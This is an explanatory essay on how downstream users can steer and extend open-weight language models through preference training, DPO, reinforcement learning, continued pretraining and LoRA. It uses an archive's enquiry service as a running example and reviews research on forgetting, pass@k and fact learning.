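The penalty explains the second row. Moving from 1% to 99.6% produces a KL divergence of about 4.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, which is less than the reward gain of almost one point. At β = 0.5 it would be 2.3, more than any possible gain in reward, so the best model moves only to 7%.

For the archive, the 1% answer could be a reply that ends with a correctly formatted shelf mark. The model's training data included catalogues, so it occasionally produces such replies, and preference training can make them standard. The one-in-a-billion answer could be the name of a donor who appears nowhere in the training data. The model could produce that name only by chance, and the chance would still be negligible after being multiplied by 22,000.

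In the first row, a reward gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters prefer the higher-reward answer and 27% prefer the other. If both answers started out equally probable, a model trained with β at 1 would reproduce that split, but with β at 0.1 it would give the majority's answer practically every time. At that lower setting, if a quarter of the archive's staff liked longer replies, the trained model would barely reflect their preference.

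### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the reward model and the reinforcement learning altogether. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two language models:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is too expensive to calculate, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer one answer then depends only on how much more or less likely each answer has become. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on this directly, with the loss

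−log σ( β log[π(*y*₁|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₂|*x*)] )

Before DPO training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.1 falls only to 0.63. In each update, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

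DPO suits a user like the archive because it needs only a file of preference pairs and two copies of the model. With LoRA, one copy is enough, because the software can compute the reference model's probabilities by turning off the adapter.

The loss gives the user only limited control over the model's answers. Because the loss depends on the difference between the two ratios, it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

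The number of people who judge each pair also matters. If everyone prefers the same answer, or only one person is asked, no finite reward gap fits the data perfectly, because σ approaches 1 without reaching it. The loss therefore keeps falling as the model moves further from the reference model, whatever the value of β. This would happen to an archive with one judgement per pair, so when it stops training could matter as much as β.

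### Does reweighting mean that nothing new can appear?

The formula for the optimum suggests a simple argument against downstream control. If preference training only reweights answers the reference model could already give, it can't add new ones, so the user just chooses from what the upstream developer supplied.

Taken literally, the premise that a model "could already" produce an answer excludes almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small. A large enough ratio of reward to β can also raise the probability of any text. In the two-answer example, the one-in-a-billion answer reaches 50% once β falls to about 0.048. The more serious obstacle is that reinforcement learning learns only from answers the model samples. If it samples 32 answers to a prompt, it has a 28% chance of finding an answer with a probability of 1%. For a one-in-a-billion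 answer, the chance is about one in 31 million. The reward for an answer that is never sampled has no effect, so training can fall well short of the optimum for rare answers.

Real training also departs from the optimum in ways that make the reference model less of a limit:

- Users often stop before training converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with simply stopping at a chosen KL divergence.
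- Users can drop the penalty. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, did so with LoRA on models of 1 to 3 billion weights, and accuracy on reasoning tasks held up. The models moved further from the reference at higher ranks, which suggests that the adapter itself was restraining them, although these were short, exploratory runs.
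- Users can replace the reference model with the newly trained one and start again. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the one-in-a-billion answer would go from 0.002% after one round to 33% after two and 99.99% after three, if every round reached its optimum.
- With DPO, the preferred answer doesn't have to come from the model. An archivist can write it.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. An answer that is rare for one prompt can become common because training rewarded similar answers to other prompts, where they were easier to find. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about code. This effect lets users change answers to more prompts, but less precisely, because they can't fully choose where it happens.

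Whether the result counts as new depends on what made the answer rare. A reply with a probability of one in a billion may consist of nine choices, each of which the model makes one time in ten. If the reward gives credit for partial success, training can make these choices more likely one at a time, until the model writes replies that it would practically never have written before. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning extends reasoning ability in this way. The donor's name is different because the model has no partial successes to build on. A reward model made from the same language model wouldn't recognise the right name either, unless it had learned the name from the comparisons.

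So the argument doesn't always hold, but it helps predict what will be difficult. Preference training works best on answers the model already gives sometimes. For much rarer answers, someone has to supply the information through the preference pairs, the reward or an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning.

### RL's Razor

Control also depends on whether the model keeps the abilities the user wanted to preserve. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, dozens in all, and then gave them six unrelated tests. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier scores, while the supervised ones lost a good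 deal, especially after maths. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty to keep the models close to the original.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that most tasks have many correct solutions, and the two training methods lead to different ones. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely, so it tends to settle on a solution close to what the model was already doing. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whichever solution the examples contain, however far that is from the model's original behaviour. The "razor" is the claim that, among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the reward only marks answers as right or wrong.

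The researchers studied the link to forgetting in a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. How much the network forgot about clothing depended closely on the KL divergence between the old and new versions, measured only on the digits. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small network, which is more evidence that a small change in weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

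If forgetting depends on how far a model moves from the original, supervised fine-tuning on the right examples should cause no more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

In another test, a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers still caused little forgetting, so learning from wrong answers does not seem to explain the method's advantage. SimPO, a preference method that trains on fixed pairs of answers from outside the model, caused forgetting similar to that of supervised fine-tuning. DPO usually trains on fixed pairs too, so it may have the same weakness. However, DPO uses a reference model and SimPO does not, so the result may not carry over.

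Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. This still caused substantial forgetting when the original model had written all the answers, but much less when the model wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. The archive could do something similar by having the model draft replies, training it on the ones staff approve, and then asking the updated model for new drafts.

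### Challenges from 2026

Several later experiments suggest that poor training settings caused much of the forgetting that researchers had blamed on supervised fine-tuning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated one of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer general-knowledge questions. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task, and the model kept almost all of its other abilities. In a tool-use experiment, gentler settings lowered the model's score on the new task by one percentage point but reduced the drop in its scores on old tasks by nine points.

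Most of the other comparisons are with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model trains on its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that can see the example answer. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, it gained 23 points and lost 10 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 27 and lost 5. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps users who can do only a few trial runs.

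Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of which model writes the training answers. They trained a small model to match a larger one's token probabilities on answers written either by the large model or by the small model itself, keeping everything else the same. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. Training on its own answers did help the small model with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle. The setup has no reward, so it tests the effect of using a model's own samples but not reinforcement learning as a whole.

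There are also exceptions to the rule that KL divergence predicts forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that kept more of its earlier ability after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning moved its outputs further in KL. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured distance differently and found two models that had drifted equally far, though one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The second paper's setup was small, and its reinforcement learning run raised the maths score by only 2.4 points, so that run's very low forgetting is weak evidence.

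Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers still looks like the safer default, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that supervised fine-tuning must cause more forgetting. A low learning rate seems to provide much of the same protection. With either method, users have to test old abilities as well as the new one, because Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign of forgetting in the training loss or in how far the weights had moved. A short check may be enough. They arrived at the same settings with three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and refusals of harmful requests, as with their full set of nine.

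### What the user sets and what the reference model brings

A user who runs preference training on downloaded weights has substantial control over what counts as a good answer, because they choose the prompts, the people who compare the answers and the instructions those people follow. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The archive could have its own staff compare the answers instead. It could also replace part of the reward model with a program that looks up each shelf mark in the catalogue, which would add information that neither the language model nor a typical rater has.

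The user also chooses the learning rate, when to stop, and β, which sets how strongly training penalizes changes from the starting model. The same penalty applies to every kind of change, so a high β helps preserve the model's grammar and general knowledge but also the developer's account of the border war. Lowering β makes that account easier to change, but everything else can drift further too.

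The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the penalty can keep a model from forgetting an earlier task only if the new data are similar enough to the old data. If the archive trains on readers' enquiries, the penalty doesn't measure changes in the model's ability to summarise a long report. Mixing in examples of earlier tasks is a more direct safeguard. In the theoretical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone eventually removes the old behaviour, while mixing in a fixed share of old examples preserves the same share of the old behaviour.

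The reference model determines how likely each answer is before preference fine-tuning starts, and therefore how much reward is needed to change that likelihood. It also retains the effects of the developer's own preference training, which the user may want to keep. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models that had already had preference training on school maths, the models' safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence grew, though less in larger models.

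Users can choose a different reference model, but only from those that developers release. To avoid a developer's preference training, the archive could start from the base model and do its own, if the developer had released that base model.

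## Does fine-tuning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Preference training works best on answers the model already gives sometimes. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuning in general also mostly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, a downstream user can't get much beyond what the upstream developer's pretraining data made possible. The archive could still get its house style, but training on staff replies wouldn't make the model write the national language well.

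### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis and proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". They argued that alignment, the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. A base model can continue a text as a forum quarrel, a news report or a patient explanation, and on this view alignment only teaches it to choose the explanation.

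If fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote 200 of the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. It also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

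The competing models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows how few examples it takes to turn a strong base model into a usable assistant. It is weaker evidence about abilities, because the crowd workers chose the answer they preferred, and people can prefer a clear, well-organised answer that is wrong.

### The argument from small amounts of information

Other researchers got similar results by training very few parameters, or by writing a careful prompt and training nothing. Together these results support the argument that fine-tuning selects abilities the model already has and does not create them. A thousand examples, a small adapter or a prompt can be enough to make a base model do a complex task well. These hold too little information to contain the ability to do the task, so the model must have had that ability already.

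The argument depends on how much information fine-tuning supplies, and a count of examples or parameters is only a rough measure of that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced both with a single quantity, which they call task complexity. A task consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score when it can use the model:

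*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = min { length of *P* : score of *P* with access to θ ≥ δ }

The complexity of the task from scratch is defined the same way, but without θ. A program that solved school maths problems from scratch would need rules for reading English, planning the steps and doing the sums. With a model's weights available, the program could be a few lines that load the model and prompt it. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex from scratch but simple given a pretrained model.

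No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones in several ways and measured their lengths. Some programs contained a compressed prompt. Others contained compressed training examples, which they unpacked and used to fine-tune the model. Others contained the weights of a finished adapter. The tests covered SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and both sizes of Olmo 3, mostly in versions from before midtraining.

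On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The script that runs the model probably accounts for more than half of the program, so its length overstates how much information it took to improve the model. A program of 3,992 bits similarly raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

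Raising the larger model's GSM8K score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. Even the largest programs did not score much higher.

Post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach a model's best score. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case. For the post-trained model, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the scores. A customer who starts from the post-trained model can therefore use these abilities with very little effort. But Ai2 decided which abilities to make this accessible, and a customer who wants a different one may still need the longer program.

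### What a short program proves

The measured lengths are upper bounds, since shorter, undiscovered programs may exist. They also leave out the resources needed to find the program. The length of an adapter program includes the adapter's weights but not the data used to train them, which for maths was 395,000 examples. A user with 3,000 examples may never find an adapter as good.

The effect of post-training is also hard to isolate. The post-training data for both model families included training problems for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the drop in program length. Olmo 3's midtraining, which added a lot of maths, may explain some of it too.

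A more basic difficulty is that the definition puts no limit on how long a program runs. A short program could make an untrained network play chess against itself until it played well. So even though a short program contains little information, it doesn't prove that the network already had the ability.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly answered this question by applying the same methods to Olmo 3 7B with random weights. Their best program scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% with the pretrained weights. Pretraining was clearly essential, but this result doesn't show whether it supplied the ability itself or made the ability much easier to learn, as knowing Spanish makes it easier to learn Portuguese.

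Both explanations have similar practical implications for the downstream user, who needs only a small amount of the right data because of the upstream developer's pretraining. They differ in their predictions for larger amounts of data. If fine-tuning only reveals existing abilities, adding more data should soon stop helping.

### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested that prediction in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, following instructions and questions that take two steps to answer. Scores kept rising throughout that range, roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about the same factor.

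GPT-4o then classified the errors in Llama 3's wrong answers. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the models trained on thousands more.

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the maths version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, comparing their answers to the same problems, chose the LIMA version's in 84% of cases and the maths version's in fewer than 1%. This casts doubt on the original evidence for the hypothesis, because Zhou and colleagues relied on preference judgements, which can miss a threefold difference in accuracy.

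Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their version of the hypothesis does not predict that scores will level off. Its definition includes the target score, so a task can be simple at 72% and very complex at 90%. The defence is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues claimed that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues claim only that short programs reach relatively high scores on many tasks, without specifying how short or how high.

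The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra concludes that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning gives a model the style of step-by-step reasoning, and that further examples help but bring small gains for their cost. For a downstream user, the first few hundred examples are therefore likely to produce the most visible improvement. Someone who judges the model by how its answers look might stop there, well before accuracy stops improving.

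### Layout and arithmetic

Another way to test the hypothesis is to limit which part of the model can change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the output layer of the base Llama 2 model to imitate Meta's fine-tuned chat version. They froze all the layers that combine information from different parts of the text. The training could therefore change which token the model chose in a given internal state, but not how it arrived at that state. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever this method could recover.

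The new output layer alone matched the chat version's perfect scores on tests of toxic and harmful output. On GSM8K, it recovered a little over half of the improvement. The 7-billion-weight model rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version, and the 13-billion-weight model rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, compared with 32.4%.

In one problem, the model had to find the total cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it worked out the cost of each item correctly but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The chat version got it right. Laying out the steps was enough to correct the method, but the final sum required the model to combine several earlier numbers accurately, an ability Chen and colleagues attribute to the deeper layers.

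Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to defining a change as superficial only if an output layer can express it. They found that training this layer in Olmo 3 7B produced neither short programs nor high scores. A change can contain very little information and still affect every layer. For example, the 13-value adapter for Qwen adjusted matrices throughout the model.

The objection succeeds against the claim that better maths requires a large change, but not against Chen and colleagues' main result that better maths required more than a change in how the model chooses its words. Changing refusals and tone required much less, at least in these older models and on these tests.

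### Counting attempts with pass@k

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for the hypothesis, because a model that tries out its own answers could in principle discover solutions that nobody showed it. Researchers test for this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and comparing how many problems it solves. They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the model's average accuracy on a single attempt.

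If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem 60% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
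| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as accurate on a single attempt, but it reliably solves only one of the two problems and can no longer solve the other. The original model can solve both given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, coding and image-based problems. On Minerva, a set of advanced maths and science problems, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the base model could also solve nearly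 every problem the trained model could.

A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

By contrast, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model given supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts the models were given. Together with the results on forgetting, this suggests a trade-off between keeping old abilities and gaining new ones. Reinforcement learning tends to preserve old abilities because the model learns from its own answers, but for the same reason it has trouble finding solutions that the model doesn't already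 produce.

### The dispute in late 2026

Yue and colleagues tested the training methods in common use and left open whether much longer training would give a different result. Several later experiments found the same crossing. In one, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model gained 2.1 points in pass@1, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the original model solves only occasionally, where training commits the model to one approach and the rarer correct ones disappear. The paper proposes a way to preserve those rarer solutions but does not claim that the method discovers new ones.

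Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied what reinforcement learning changes within an answer. The training raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but produced 90% of the gain, raising accuracy to 18.4%.

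A surprising amount of the gain came from the opening word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later substitutions added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most likely token at those places helped much less, so greater decisiveness alone does not explain the gain. The mixture of the two models also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems when given 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

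These results fit neither extreme very well. The base model could write nearly all of a successful solution, which suggests it already had most of the ability. But it rarely made the decisions that led to one, and just making its likely outputs even more likely did not reproduce the improvement on these problems.

There is also evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model solves. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when a model never solves a problem. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 256 answers per problem to find the problems each model solved rarely or never. They fine-tuned that model on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning on a suitable mix of difficulties. They ran three rounds of this procedure.

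Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, final pass@256 on maths tests averaged 9.8 points higher than in the original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range without this kind of help.

Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the 9.8-point gain, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. The gain also doesn't prove that the original models lacked the ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256. The original models may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, but too rarely for the test to detect.

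Zhang and colleagues still described the question as debated in October 2026. The evidence indicates that standard reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, and often makes it lose some rare ones, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never produce new abilities. The clearest gains so far come from procedures that bring in outside solutions for problems the model can't yet solve.

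The distinction also matters less to some users than to researchers. A reader who writes to the archive gets one reply, so a model that produced a good reply once in 50 attempts would help only if staff had time to find it. Raising that rate to 90% would be a great improvement, even if pass@256 stayed the same.

### Elicitation, recombination and acquisition

People disagree partly because they use "ability" to mean different things. Fine-tuning can improve performance in at least three ways, each of which requires something different from the user.

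Elicitation makes a model reliably show an ability it already has. The usual sign is that the original model can produce a good result with a better prompt or more attempts. LIMA's conversational style fits this description, as do the gains from very short programs. Elicitation needs little data, but the user can only bring out what the upstream developer's training already produced.

Recombination joins skills that the model has but rarely uses together. A model might recall facts and do sums reliably, yet almost never choose the right order of steps for a long problem. Training could then make it solve problems it almost never solved before, without teaching it the individual steps. Zhang and colleagues' mixture of two models may be an example, since a few decisions changed what the base model did with skills it already had. In practice, recombination is hard to distinguish from eliciting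 a rare solution.

In acquisition, fine-tuning adds an ability the model did not have, so the information has to come from the training data or the reward. Signs of acquisition are that the original model fails with every reasonable prompt, that it also fails at the component skills, and that performance keeps improving with more relevant data. None of these signs is conclusive. Maths scores can keep rising with more data even when the model already had much of the ability, and no number of failed attempts proves that an ability is absent.

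### The archive's own language

The gain in French translation seems to come from bringing out an existing ability. A program of 3,992 bits is far too short to contain French vocabulary and grammar, so Olmo 3 must have learned them earlier, presumably from French passages that got past Ai2's English-only filter. Text in a small national language would have been much less likely to get through.

The archive's model writes the national language clumsily. It may have learned the language poorly, or it may be able to write better than it usually does. To find out before training anything, the archive could put several good replies in the prompt, generate 20 answers to each of 50 real enquiries, and ask native speakers to mark them. If some answers are fluent, fine-tuning on the staff's replies may be enough to make the model write fluently most of the time. If every answer contains invented word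 endings or phrases translated literally from English, the model probably hasn't learned part of the language, and a few thousand replies are unlikely to teach it.

Continued pretraining is the main way to add what a model lacks. It starts from the pretrained weights and trains on new text, using next-token prediction as in the original pretraining. For the archive, this text would be its digitised newspapers. The model would learn spelling, word forms and sentence structure from every line, whereas example replies cover only a narrow range of subjects and phrases.

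Large-scale training of this kind clearly improved Olmo 3's maths and Llama 2's programming. But even if the newspapers contain a billion tokens, that is only 1% of the amount used in Olmo 3's midtraining. The gains in code and maths are also an imperfect guide to the gains to expect in a new language, because the models' earlier training already included a lot of both.

A further disadvantage of small, specialised collections is that learning from them after pretraining is highly data-inefficient, according to *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026). Yang's remedy is to have a model generate a larger and more varied body of text from the collection, then train on that text. The method is meant for teaching knowledge. To use it for language, the archive would need a model that already writes the language well, or the generated text would repeat the mistakes that the training was meant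 to remove.

The model could also learn outdated spellings from old issues of the newspapers and misspelled words from scanning errors. Training on the newspapers wouldn't remove the limits set by a small adapter or the developer's tokenizer.

To test whether continued pretraining adds ability, the archive could train copies of the model on 1%, 10% and all of the newspapers, then fine-tune each copy on the same staff replies. It would also need a fourth copy fine-tuned only on the replies. Native speakers could then judge all four copies' answers to new enquiries without knowing which copy wrote each answer.

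If the copy without newspapers did nearly as well as the others, the model was probably already better at the language than it had seemed, and the replies brought this out. If quality rose steadily with the amount of newspaper text, the model was probably learning something new. The enquiries are a better test than unseen newspaper articles, because a model can get better at predicting articles just by learning how journalists write.

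The archive should also compare several downloadable models before it trains any of them. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned different base models on the same examples, the models that started out better at a task stayed better at every amount of data. A model pretrained on more of the national language could therefore help the archive more than any training it can do with its own newspapers.

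## Adding and correcting facts

A better base model may write the national language well, but it won't contain the facts about what is in the archive's boxes, so the archive has to supply them.

Facts are harder to train into a model than style, partly because each fact appears in fewer examples. Every staff reply is an example of the house style, while a particular deposit might come up in only one of them. The model also has to answer questions that use a fact differently from the training sentence. If the archive trains its model on the sentence "Box 214 holds the letters of Marta Tamm", her name becomes more likely after "Box 214 holds". But readers usually ask where her letters are, so the model has to get from the name to the number, which the sentence didn't train it to do. Another reader might ask for papers by the founder of the country's first girls' school. To answer, the model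 has to combine the box number with a second fact, that Tamm founded the school.

"Learning a fact" can mean three things, which require different tests. A model has memorised a fact if it can repeat it in wording close to the training text. It knows the fact if it can also use it in new wordings, in reverse and as a step towards another answer. It believes the fact, in a purely behavioural sense, if it relies on it in tasks that never mention it and keeps to it when someone argues the opposite.

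### New facts from questions and answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about teaching models facts through example answers. To find which facts Google's PaLM 2-S lacked, they collected 170 answers to each question using ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

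The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the rest, and its answers to the test questions got worse. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

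Both amounts are shares of the whole training set, so if half the facts in a set are known and half are unknown, the benefit and the harm roughly cancel once the model has learned them all. The worst case was 50 passes through unknown facts only. The model then correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

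*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two later explanations. A fine-tuned model may answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it learned for unknown facts. Those answers may also become more likely in unrelated contexts. PaLM 2 is now an old model, and it saw each new fact as a single question and answer, so the PaLM 2 results are better evidence about that way of teaching than about fine-tuning in general.

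### How many facts an adapter can hold

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) found similar harm with LoRA in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They trained rank-1 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on 1 to 3,000 facts the model didn't know, then tested it on all 21,036 questions in their collection. The adapters learned every fact when trained on 500, and 98% when trained on 3,000. But the test reused the training questions, so it only measured memorisation.

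Before training, the model always answered 2,732 of the questions correctly. Learning one new fact made it fail completely on 5 of these, and learning ten made it fail on 409. When it learned 500 new facts, each paired with one it already knew, it failed on 802. Learning 100 new facts did less damage than learning ten.

The model originally declined to answer 15% of the questions, but after learning ten facts it declined none. It began repeating the same few answers, and gave "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times. For an enquiry service, losing the ability to answer "I don't know" may be worse than losing some general knowledge.

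Some of this damage was probably avoidable. Pletenev and colleagues trained for ten passes at a high learning rate and didn't study early stopping. Gentler settings greatly reduced forgetting in experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

Storage space doesn't seem to limit how many facts an adapter can add. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. On a very small model, adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with about 4 for full fine-tuning. Feed-forward adapters stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could in principle hold 300,000 random six-digit shelf marks, which contain about 20 bits each.

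In practice, adapters can run out of capacity much sooner. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to memorise a directory of invented names and phone numbers. Accuracy fell as the directory grew, and fell earlier at lower ranks. Even a single large adapter couldn't accurately store a directory of 64,000 tokens, which contains only about a million bits. Training time may explain part of the gap, because Tan and colleagues trained for up to 256,000 steps to get their highest figures.

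Splitting the directory among several small adapters kept accuracy high, as long as the software always picked the right one. In another test, Back and colleagues had the software pick an adapter by comparing the question with the texts each adapter was trained on. It picked the wrong one often enough that the results could be worse than with a single adapter for everything.

Tan and colleagues also confirmed that reinforcement learning is a poor way to add facts. They planted secrets made of random digits in the answers of some training records. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely produced the right digits.

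### Many documents about the same fact

Later methods do better by presenting each fact in many forms. Back and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on recent scientific papers, then had a judge model score the adapted model's answers about the papers. The average score was 3.2 after training on the raw text, 5.9 after training on questions and answers generated from the papers, and 6.8 after training on those questions and answers together with the original text, summaries and rewritten versions.

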